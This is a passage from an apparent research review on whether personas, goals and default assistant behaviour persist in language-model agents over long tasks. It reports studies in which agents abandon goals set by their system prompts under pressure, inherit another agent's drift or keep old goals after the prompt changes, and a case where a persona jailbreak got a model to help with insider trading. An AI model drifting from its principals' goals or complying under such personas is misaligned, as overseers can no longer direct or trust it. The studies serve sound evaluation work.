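However, an agent can get a high ratio without responding to the market at all. For example, one persona could always buy, one always hold and one always sell, except that each picks one of the other two actions at random on 5% of days. Two runs of the same persona would then differ on about 10% of days, and runs of different personas on about 95%, for a ratio of about 10.

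To detect this, the researchers calculated the entropy of each agent's actions:

entropy = −Σ *p* · ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of days on which the agent chose each action. Entropy is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and about 1.10 if it buys, holds and sells equally often. The overconfident Gemini agent's entropy was between 0.00 and 0.01 under all three ways of giving it the persona. This is action collapse, in which a model reduces a persona to its most stereotypical action. In a selected set of 20 conditions, lower entropy went with a higher separation ratio for returns (a correlation of −0.72), so some of the agents whose personas looked most distinctive also varied their actions least.

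An agent's runs can be identical without its persona having collapsed. In a second period of Apple trading, Gemini made the same decisions in all five herding runs, but those decisions changed with the price. An agent that buys after rises and sells after falls is using its persona to interpret what it sees. A test for collapse therefore has to measure how an agent responds to the market as well as whether its runs match.

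Wang and colleagues also describe the opposite failure. With the overconfident persona, five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the same Apple data ended with returns from −27% to +12%. They call this noisy policy switching and suggest that the model wasn't trading in a consistent way over time. But the range of returns doesn't show that the model lost its overconfidence. It still traded on 61% of days, six times as often as without a persona, and two overconfident people could make very different bets. The runs also used a setting that made the model's choices partly random, and in a volatile market a few different choices can lead to very different returns.

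### Examples, reasoning and fine-tuning

In the worked example, a share fell 1.2% in a day despite slightly better revenue than expected. The overconfident trader bought, the loss-averse one held and the herding one sold. With this example, the personas were clearly different in all four models, but the separation between them did not always improve. For GPT-5.4-mini's returns, the ratio rose from 1.21 to 3.40 on Apple shares and fell from 1.78 to 1.48 on Tesla. The overconfident Gemini agent still bought every day.

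To test whether the models were copying the action in the example, the researchers wrote an example with good news in which all three traders bought. The loss-averse agents then bought on only 0.4% to 5.2% of days, and the personas remained distinct. Switching between examples changed 20% to 27% of actions on average, so the example influenced the models' decisions, but they did not just copy it.

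Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help either. When GPT-5.4-mini traded Apple shares, reasoning made the personas' returns more distinct but their actions less distinct. The overconfident Gemini agent reasoned about the day's evidence and still bought almost every time.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,202 examples labelled with decisions that GPT-4.1-mini had made from news sentiment and price trends. The overconfident agent's actions became more varied. The loss-averse agent held every day because 813 of the 816 decisions labelled for that persona were to hold, as the researchers acknowledge. This result is a poor test of whether training can make a trait last, but it shows how easily training data can teach a model a stereotype.

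### Traits that last, miss or misfire

Models can express loss aversion, although it appeared only weakly in THEATRON. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 24,000 agent-scenario pairs. Without a profile, the models were less loss-averse than people, but suitable profiles raised their loss aversion to human levels or above.

The way THEATRON defines its actions may be part of the problem. The loss-averse persona describes leaving positions early and locking in profits, but the researchers looked for more holding after a loss. Traders usually use "hold" to mean keeping shares, but in THEATRON it means staying out of the market for a day, and the prompts without a worked example don't include this definition. Selling in THEATRON means betting that the share price will fall. The loss-averse Qwen3-14B agent sold on 77% of days in the second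 Apple period, when the share rose 30.5%, but it may well have been trying to get out of the market. If a model misreads its options in this way, its trait leads to the wrong actions, and repeating the persona would not help.

The overconfident Gemini agent bought almost every day in both Apple periods, so its results differed only because the market did. It lost about as much as the share in the first period, when the price fell 17.4%, and captured the full rise in the second.

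Wang and colleagues do not compare the early and late parts of an episode, so they do not measure decay directly, but some of their results limit how much could have occurred. In the second Apple period, the herding Gemini agent followed the price on 95% of 101 days, compared with 13.5% without a persona. Even if all of the roughly five exceptions had fallen in the last 25 days, it would still have followed the price on about 80% of those days. At least one trait therefore remained strong through a hundred decisions without a reminder and without the agent simply repeating one action.

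The herding trait was easy to apply because its persona includes an explicit instruction to buy when prices are rising and sell when they are falling. More importantly, the context did not grow. Each day's prompt included the previous day's result and the running return, but no other record of earlier decisions. The persona therefore stayed close by in the context, much as if the agent were reminded of it every day. THEATRON suggests that making many decisions does not by itself weaken a trait, but it cannot show what happens when the context also contains the full history of those decisions.

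A direct test could combine features of both benchmarks. It would give agents opposite personas, keep every past day in their context, and use positions that close daily. A control group would receive the same prompts without the history. If the gap between the personas narrowed only in the agents that kept their history, the growing context would be the likely cause.

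## How pressure, feedback and an agent's own past actions change its course

An agent's context grows during a long task, but other things usually change too. By step 100, people may have argued with the agent, its actions may have gone well or badly, and its context contains a hundred examples of its own behaviour. Experiments have isolated the effects of pressure and past actions fairly well, but the effect of context length only partly. The studies that come closest to testing feedback do not isolate its effect.

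The best-controlled of these experiments assign the agent a goal, such as maximising profits, instead of a trait. Goals and prompted traits both begin as a few sentences near the start of the context and compete with everything that arrives later, so something that weakens one could plausibly weaken the other. The size of the effect probably does not carry over, because a goal specifies an outcome. A program can check each purchase against that outcome, and a rival goal can require the opposite purchase. A trait describes how an agent works. Cautious and bold managers can both maximise profits, and few emails would ask an agent to change its traits.

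### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (AIES 2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each share suited one goal and worked against the other. Every quarter, the agent used its tools to check the market and trade shares.

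In some runs, the agent came under pressure for 30 quarters. Investors and staff emailed complaints about the fund's direction, and news articles reported that the fund was struggling or that its rivals were thriving. The agent also received distracting technical questions on unrelated topics. Once it had begun to drift, it saw articles praising its new strategy. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

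The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without it:

drift = φ(no pressure) − φ(pressure)

Here φ is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. If that fraction is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A negative result counts as 0. Both runs cover the same number of quarters, so time alone cannot explain a large gap between them.

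When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profits, both scoring above 0.9. Drift almost disappeared when the researchers strengthened the prompt by calling profits the agent's "one and only goal" and telling it to ignore emissions completely, with a matching version for the other goal.

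Pressure does cause drift, at least with a weak prompt, but it is less clear that the agents had lost track of their goal. A human manager told to maximise profits, who then heard from many investors about emissions, might reasonably conclude that the owners had changed their minds. The stronger prompt rules out that interpretation, which could be why it worked so well.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison, with and without persuasive comments in code, and also found that pressure increased violations. The nearest equivalent for traits is the chat version of AgentPersonaBench, where pressure from another speaker affected weaker models much more than GPT-6 Astra.

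### Leaving a goal and coming back

Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents could return to a goal after setting it aside. The main goal was to minimise emissions, but the prompt told the agent to pursue profits first, as a means to that goal, until the fund met a condition such as managing more than $5 billion. This phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the 10 quarters after it. The agent had to notice that the fund had met the condition, then sell its high-emission shares and buy cleaner ones. All runs used the strong prompt.

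In 240 runs with and without pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in a way that raised its drift score, but it sometimes failed to sell the old ones. Its score for failing to sell was 0.72 after 64 quarters of chasing profits, with pressure to continue. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure. In general, agents drifted more after a longer temporary phase, and they were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

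A longer temporary phase means a longer context, a more complicated portfolio and more examples of the agent pursuing profits. To find out which of these mattered, Arike and colleagues altered the history before the scored quarters began, using phases of up to 32 quarters for most of the tests:

| Change to the history | Result |
|---|---|
| One message of equal length that repeats a single token | Much less drift in nearly every case, with little increase as the message gets longer |
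| Random strings in place of the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results | Drift increases with the number of replaced replies |
| A history written by another model | GPT-4o mini drifts less after Sonnet's history, and Sonnet drifts more after GPT-4o mini's |
| An empty context, with the portfolio unchanged | Drift does not increase with the length of the earlier phase |

The last test suggests that the portfolio did not cause the drift, because drift stopped increasing when the agent had the same shares but no record of buying them. But emptying the context also shortens it, so this test cannot separate the effect of context length from that of past actions. The repeated token kept the context long without any record of profit-seeking, and most of the drift disappeared. Together, the two results suggest that the drift comes from what the history contains.

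These results do not fully rule out length as a cause. A model can probably ignore thousands of copies of one token easily, whereas the theory of attention decay is about varied text from other sources. The test is therefore good evidence against distance from the prompt as the cause, but weaker evidence against dilution by meaningful text.

The results with random strings are harder to interpret because an agent that copies the strings cannot call its tools, so it gets the highest possible drift score without having adopted the rival goal. The test shows that a model may continue even a meaningless pattern, but not that it picks up a goal from its past purchases. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and most of the differences in the test with swapped histories were not statistically significant. An earlier version of their paper, *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and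 colleagues, 2025), also points out that the experiments cover only goals given in a prompt. A goal or trait trained into the model might respond differently.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An arithmetic experiment better separates the effect of length from that of past behaviour. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

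Models became less accurate both as the task got longer and as the history contained more errors. Accuracy fell after turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct, probably because of length. It fell further at turn 100 when the researchers added errors to the history, and the errors caused this drop because the number of turns had not changed. In the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, length had almost no effect over 100 turns, but errors in the history still led to new ones.

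Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were about as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking models without this ability to check their work did not fully prevent the drop in accuracy after wrong answers.

Accuracy is not a personality trait, but if wrong answers can make further wrong answers more likely, a harmless habit such as skipping tests should be at least as easy to pick up, because it is not a failure at the task. Sinha and colleagues did not test this. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same Qwen3 family could maintain a simple counter when they could not maintain a running total, because the counter only required adding 1.

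### Conversational inertia

Language models learn well from examples in a prompt. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that agents acting in an environment treat their own previous replies as examples to imitate too, even when those replies were poor. They call this conversational inertia. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes something similar in conversation, where models stuck to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was bad as when it was good.

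The researchers found a matching pattern in the models' attention. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the context grew, the total weight on the model's own replies rose, the weight on the user's messages stayed roughly level, and the weight on the system prompt fell. If the same shift occurs when the system prompt contains a persona, the persona may lose attention mainly to the agent's own output. That would fit poorly with the theory of Li and colleagues, in which text from other sources causes most of the persona's decay.

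They then compared three ways of managing the context in eight environments, including a maze, web shopping and several games. One kept the whole history, and another kept only the last six rounds. The third, called clipping, let the history build up to 12 rounds and then deleted all but the latest one. These are the average scores:

| Model | Whole history | Last six rounds | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
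| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

All three models did better with less history. This could be because the context was shorter or because the models had fewer of their own past actions to imitate, since deleting a round changes both. Comparing the second and third methods is more useful because both give the model about the same amount of history on average. Clipping still did better, perhaps because occasionally removing nearly all the history gives the agent a chance to abandon a bad habit.

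A test in the maze comes closest to isolating the effect of the agent's own actions. Every run began at the same position with the same task and a record of four earlier moves, which either led efficiently towards that position (left, left, up, up) or went back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent could then take up to 60 steps, and the researchers ran 64 episodes.

Agents with the back-and-forth record explored much less effectively. With a six-round window, the four bad moves soon dropped out of the context, yet the agent scored only 3.1, compared with 32.8 with clipping. By the time the original moves had gone, the agent had apparently added similar moves of its own. An early pattern can therefore outlast the text that started it. (The two records also contain slightly different information about the maze, which might account for part of the difference between good and bad starts.)

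Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it would choose with a shorter history. This weakened the attention pattern and raised the average score with clipping from 68.9 to 72.5. They do not claim to have proved that the attention pattern causes the imitation, and the training could have improved the model in other ways. All of the evidence comes from small or older models, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off.

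### Drift inherited from another agent

More recent models can still pick up drift from their history, even when they resist pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, returned to the investment fund with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. They also included GPT-4o-mini for comparison. They ran each test with 10 random seeds and used a score that depends on the current portfolio:

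drift(*t*) = 0.5 − 0.5 · (right shares − wrong shares) / total budget

An agent scores 0 if it puts all its money into shares that suit its goal and 1 if it puts all of it into shares that don't. With 70% in suitable shares, 20% in unsuitable ones and 10% unspent, it scores 0.25. Unlike a running total, this score can return to 0 if the agent corrects itself.

The agents had to maximise profits for 30 quarters while messages pushed them towards lower emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted. The newer models all stayed at about zero, apart from minor fluctuations. Next, the researchers took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 more quarters, with the same goal and continued pressure. Many of them failed to recover:

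| Model | Recovers after GPT-4o-mini's drift under pressure | Recovers after its 32-quarter temporary goal | Adopts a new goal despite its own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No |
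| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

"No" means the model did not do so reliably, and results often varied a lot between runs. Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning generally drifted further after taking over. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble pursuing it.

The first test isolates the effect of the history well because the models faced the same kind of pressure in both conditions. They drifted only when they inherited a run in which another agent had already drifted. However, every model inherited the same GPT-4o-mini run, which may have been unusually persuasive or hard to undo.

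The inherited portfolio was part of the problem. In the second test, GPT-4o-mini had pursued emissions as a temporary goal for 32 quarters and then continued for another 10. Most newer models spent new money correctly but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Without that requirement in the prompt, GPT-5-mini also struggled in the first test, so some apparent drift came from unclear instructions.

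A further test found little connection between giving too much weight to recent messages and drifting. Each agent received a system prompt with instructions to maximise profits, followed directly by a user message with instructions to minimise emissions. Both GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt. Qwen was the next most likely to follow it, even though it was among the worst at recovering from inherited drift.

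The effect was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, run with only five seeds. Agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen drifted notably after taking over a queue from a drifting GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. An agent can also correct a queue by reordering it, whereas correcting a portfolio takes a series of sales and purchases. Every model in these tests is at least a year old, and current ones may recover better.

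### When imitation preserves a trait

The last column of the table shows runs in which each model continued from its own history. Each model spent 15 quarters maximising profits, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept maximising profits even though the prompt no longer told them to. The pressure had also reversed to favour profits, which may have contributed.

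Imitating its own past actions can also reinforce an agent's prompted trait. Suppose a careful coding agent tests each of its first 20 edits. Its context now contains 20 examples of careful work, and copying them would keep it careful even if the persona itself had lost all influence. A careless agent could stay careless in the same way. The trait effect could then remain level, or even grow, for reasons that have little to do with the original prompt. Arike and colleagues suggest that their agents may have resisted pressure under the strong prompt partly by repeating their first decisions.

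Imitating its own past actions would weaken an agent's trait if the early steps gave the trait no chance to show. A careful agent that spends its first 50 steps making urgent fixes without tests has 50 examples of untested fixes to imitate. When the emergency ends, it is in much the same position as the fund manager after a long temporary goal. The first part of an episode may therefore matter more than the episode's length.

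A developer could test whether a persona still affects behavior by deleting it halfway through some episodes. If the agents stay in character, their history is enough to sustain the trait. The experiments with goals don't establish whether this happens with personality, but the result with the rewritten prompt shows that it could.

### Bad news and questionnaire scores

Agents also receive feedback from their environment, such as a failed test, a customer complaint or an investment loss. The experiments on goals include some feedback but mix it with pressure. For example, the fund manager receives praise after it has drifted, and the emergency-room agent sees both patient deaths and messages from administrators. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to give different results to agents with the same history and compare what they do next.

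Two studies of personality instead tell a model that something has happened to it and ask it to fill in a questionnaire. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBench*, used a Big Five questionnaire with a maximum score of 60 for each trait. They tested four models in six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, and after six life events, including marriage and job loss. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points. (The paper's table of average changes is hard to reconcile with this, because it gives Claude a much smaller change after divorce than GPT-4o-mini.)

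Yu and colleagues also tested AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks for building agents, both running on GPT-4o-mini. In the different locations, conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points in GPT-4o-mini on its own, by about 4 to 6 in CAMEL, and by nearly 20 in AutoGen in several locations. AutoGen also changed the most after life events, with conscientiousness falling by 16 to 18 points after unemployment and graduation. CAMEL changed less after negative events.

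The researchers conclude that agent systems are less stable, but the evidence is weak. Both frameworks only answered the questionnaire, with no task to do and no results to react to. AutoGen's scores also fell sharply in ordinary locations and after graduation, so bad news cannot be the main explanation. The main cause may be how AutoGen handles any added context.

The runs in which Yu and colleagues set GPT-4o-mini's traits high or low are more useful for studying persistence. Before any event, extraversion scored 52.5 in the high setting and 20.9 in the low one, a gap of 31.7 points. After a divorce, the high score fell by 3.3 and the low score rose by 0.7, leaving about 88% of the gap. For neuroticism, the reported changes would leave about 79%. Scores near the ends of a scale have more room to move inwards than outwards, so even these modest losses may overstate the effect of the divorce.

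Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, tested whether such changes are more than noise. They created 100 personas, put them through 11 life events, and had them write a short reflection on each event and take a Big Five questionnaire before and after it. In the eight models used for these checks, scores changed by an average of 0.10 to 0.24 points on a five-point scale, 1.6 to 9 times as much as when the personas retook the questionnaire without an event. After three turns of unrelated conversation, 63% to 85% of the clear changes were still in the same direction.

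The changes are real but small compared with the differences between personas, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 before any event. Scores also changed about as often on traits with no known link to the event in people as on traits with one. With every model, retired personas tended to become more conscientious, whereas people tend to become less conscientious when they retire.

Wang and colleagues also asked the personas to make decisions in ten scenarios. Changes in their questionnaire scores barely predicted changes in their decisions, with correlations from 0.003 to 0.105 across the eight models.

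## Whether an agent that loses a trait returns to its default assistant behaviour

As the chatbots in *Persistent Personas?* lost their personas, their answers moved towards those they gave without a persona, which suggests that the model's default takes over. The fund-manager agents in the experiments on goals instead drifted towards a rival goal or kept repeating their earlier trades. Before concluding that an agent has returned to its default, a researcher needs to know whether the model behaves consistently without a persona and how that behaviour changes over a long task.

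### Is there a default?

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* provides the best evidence that models have consistent working habits. It analyses a sample of 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task, drawn from 345,667 records collected on 21 benchmarks. These were ordinary benchmark runs, averaging about 34 steps, rather than experiments with personas.

A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each step, picked out up to three short quotes and assigned each one to a type of behaviour, such as planning, reasoning or executing. From these labels the researchers calculated 211 measures, including how often an agent plans and how likely it is to reason after acting. They estimated how much the task and the surrounding software affected each measure and subtracted those effects. They then kept a measure only if it passed three tests:

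- A model's average on a task was similar in two random halves of its runs.
- Models that scored high on one task tended to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- Differences between models accounted for at least 10% of the remaining variation.

Two factors, planfulness and deliberateness, explained 78% of the variance in the 31 measures that passed, out of 211. A planful agent announces its next move nearly every time it acts, and once it has checked a result it goes back to planning. A deliberate agent analyses what it has just seen before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most planful model. GPT-5.1 was the least planful, and might plan once at the start and then run long batches of commands.

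The same two factors emerged each time the researchers left out one of the 12 tasks and repeated the analysis. This shows that the same behaviours go together across tasks, but not that each model keeps its position from task to task. The correlations between tasks, 0.52 for the share of planning and 0.49 for the share of reasoning, are better evidence that models keep their positions.

The researchers also measured planning separately in the early, middle and late thirds of each run. All three measures were equally closely related to the planful factor, with loadings of 0.74. A model that plans more than others at the start therefore tends to plan more than others at the end. (A decline that affected every model equally would not show up in this result.)

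The labels are not very reliable. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model found planning in 22 of those steps and the person in 11. Random errors would tend to hide differences between models, but mistaking chatty announcements for planning could create them, so the planful factor may partly measure how much an agent narrates its work.

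An agent's default behaviour is also only a tendency. Differences between models explained 24% of the variation in planning after adjustment for task and software, so runs by the same model still varied a great deal. A researcher would need many runs without a persona to establish the default before concluding that an agent had returned to it.

The researcher also cannot establish a model's default behaviour by asking it, because questionnaire answers are as poor a guide here as elsewhere. Even planfulness and self-reported conscientiousness correlated at only 0.12. Defaults differ between versions, with newer models generally more planful, so the agent has to be compared with the same version of the same model.

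### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant in models' internal activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant and a ghost, using five prompts per character. The models also answered the questions as themselves. The researchers left out answers that did not express the role, averaged the activations for each character, and looked for the main ways in which these averages differed.

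In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the second extreme. Lu and colleagues then defined a direction, the Assistant Axis:

*v* = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the characters

The position of an activation *h* along this axis is *h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖. A high value means the model is in a state typical of its default, and a low value means it is closer to playing another character. Steering the model along the axis also changes its behaviour. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its own, but after the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

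Repeating the procedure with 240 traits gave a similar result. Conscientious, methodical and calm were near the assistant's end, while flippant, mercurial and bitter were near the opposite end. Methodical behaviour is therefore close to what a model already does without being prompted for it.

Lu and colleagues tested whether models' default assistant behaviour is stable in conversations of up to 15 turns on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Another model played the user, and the models under test had no system prompt or assigned persona. These models stayed within the assistant's normal range when coding or writing but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

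The researchers found that the content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. Replies to requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits tended to be near the assistant position, while replies to emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience tended to be far from it.

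They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. The result doesn't settle this, because a message also indicates what kind of conversation it belongs to. If a therapy conversation moved a model gradually away from the assistant over ten turns, a message about trauma would still predict a position far from the assistant. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same message after different conversation histories.

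In one of their case studies, which is more relevant to assigned personas, a user told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its activations moved away from the assistant, and further still when the user asked about the broker's background. They moved back when the user asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and eventually returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen had complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

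This is what a return to the default should look like, in both activations and behaviour. But it is a single conversation, and its persona was designed to defeat the model's safety training, so it may be less stable than a trait induced by a prompt to be bold. Still, most agents receive regular practical requests. If those requests move a model back towards its default assistant behaviour, ordinary work could weaken a persona even in a short context. That would help explain why characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded faster when users asked for recipes and itineraries.

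### Holding a model near the default

Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant. With *v* scaled to length 1, the program changes the activation like this:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the model's position is 7, the program adds 3*v* to move the position up to 10. If the position is already 12, nothing changes. Capping therefore acts only when the position falls below τ, whereas ordinary steering pushes on every activation. The researchers applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ set near the assistant's average position.

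Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Other settings lowered those scores. The researchers chose the best compromise after trying many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the same settings might do slightly worse on new tests. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which most developers using commercial models do not have.

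Capping protects the default assistant behaviour, which can work against a persona that someone has assigned on purpose. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play the information broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives. That is desirable with a criminal persona, but the same cap could weaken a harmless one whose traits lie far from the assistant's.

### Questions in the middle of a coding session

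Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested the default assistant behaviour in much longer sessions. Their main source was a real Claude Code session of 9,643 messages. At each of 12 points in the session, they copied the conversation, asked the copy a question unrelated to the task and then discarded the copy, so the questions never affected the session itself.

The main test used five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 3, for disclaiming personal preferences, to 0, for committing to a preference without hedging. Late in the session, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply chose Python and praised its instant feedback.

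To isolate the effect of the session, the researchers asked the same questions after filler text of the same length. They then calculated a gap:

Δ(*t*) = (1/*n*) · Σ [*F*(*q*, *t*) − *S*(*q*, *t*)]

*F* is the average score for question *q* after filler, *S* is the average after the real session, and *n* is the number of questions. A positive gap means the session made the answers less like those of a typical assistant. Ding and colleagues call this gap "drift", but it compares two contexts at the same point, so it does not by itself show a change over time.

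They tested 23 models from 10 organisations, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, which they tested at only one point. The gap also appeared outside programming. For Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.37 in a manuscript-writing session and 0.62 in a document-work session, compared with 0.63 in the coding session.

Four Claude models show what the gap can hide:

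| Model | After filler | After the session | Gap | Session plus reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 | 2.88 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 2.77 |

(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding the scores.)

Opus 4.1 appears to be the most stable of the four models, yet it readily expressed preferences in both contexts. The scale is based on the assumption that a proper assistant denies having preferences, but Opus 4.1 evidently did not do this by default. A low score can therefore mean either that a model has left its default behaviour or that it already expressed preferences by default.

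Most of these models, including the GPT and Mistral models, were also continuing a session in which Claude had written the assistant's turns. Some of the gap may come from imitating those turns, much as agents in the investment experiments picked up another agent's drift. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested all 23 models on sessions containing the models' own responses.

### A change that is there from the start

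If the default wore away during the session, the gap should grow. A closer look at the first 1,500 messages found something else:

| Messages so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of Sonnet 4.5's gap was present after a single message. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 took 5 to 25 messages to reach a similar level, and the next thousand or so messages made little difference.

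Ding and colleagues later repeated the test on 57 sessions from 29 people, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5. The gap was again present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. The main tests gave models a fixed-length window rather than the whole session, so growing context could not have caused a steady increase in the gap. But when the researchers supplied the full history, the gap still changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end (95% interval −0.17 to 0.18).

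Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had almost the same effect as the real history, so the models seem to have responded to being in the middle of real work, whatever the work was. Sonnet 5's gap was 0.20 compared with filler and 0.68 compared with an empty context, which suggests that much of the change came from having any long text before the question.

This also helps explain why compaction did not reset the gap. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the average change was −0.03, and the 95% interval excluded a full reset. If an unrelated coding session can produce the shift, a summary of the current one probably can too. In the original session, the researchers also took the later measurement 100 messages after each compaction, when the agent was already well into new work.

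The measured size of the effect depends on the judge. In a check of 190 answers, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 gave the same score 61% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. In the larger study, Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, with a pooled value of 0.04, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 5 changed at all.

The differences between models are more reliable. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had larger gaps than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 under every family of judges. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added three newer models, scored only by Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model, 1.20, while Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01. Newer or more capable models evidently do not always have a stable default.

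### What the reminder restored

The last column of the table of Claude models shows the effect of placing a reminder of about 78 tokens just before the question. The reminder described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, followed by an instruction to give a one-line command and an example. Scores rose almost to the maximum in nearly every model.

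That is less impressive than it sounds, because the reminder practically supplies the answers. A model that has just read that it has no preferences will probably not name a favourite language. The reminder also raised Opus 4.1's score from 0.93 to 2.77, compared with 0.88 after filler. It made Opus 4.1 more guarded than its default rather than returning it to that default.

Tests on Sonnet 5 separated the effect of the reminder's wording from the effect of the interruption. The average score was 1.54 without a reminder, 2.00 with a similarly structured exchange about converting units, and 2.91 with the real reminder. About a third of the improvement therefore came from inserting any short, orderly exchange. The reminder kept its effect for around a hundred further messages, whereas the effect of repeating the session's original goal faded.

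The session also made the four Claude models 18 to 53 percentage points less likely than after filler to follow a simple instruction to output one command with no introduction or formatting. The reminder largely fixed this, but it contained an example of exactly that kind of answer. With other formats, such as a table or a list in reverse order, Sonnet 5 passed 82% of tests without help, 90% with the reminder and 89% with the exchange about units, so the talk of being an assistant added almost nothing.

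### Better tool calls, but not because of drift

An agent that drops its guarded tone might do its job better or worse. Ding and colleagues had three models predict the agent's tool call at 25 points in the coding session. The models matched the recorded arguments better when their context contained the recent session than when it contained a GPT transcript about something else. The average improvement was between 0.15 and 0.22.

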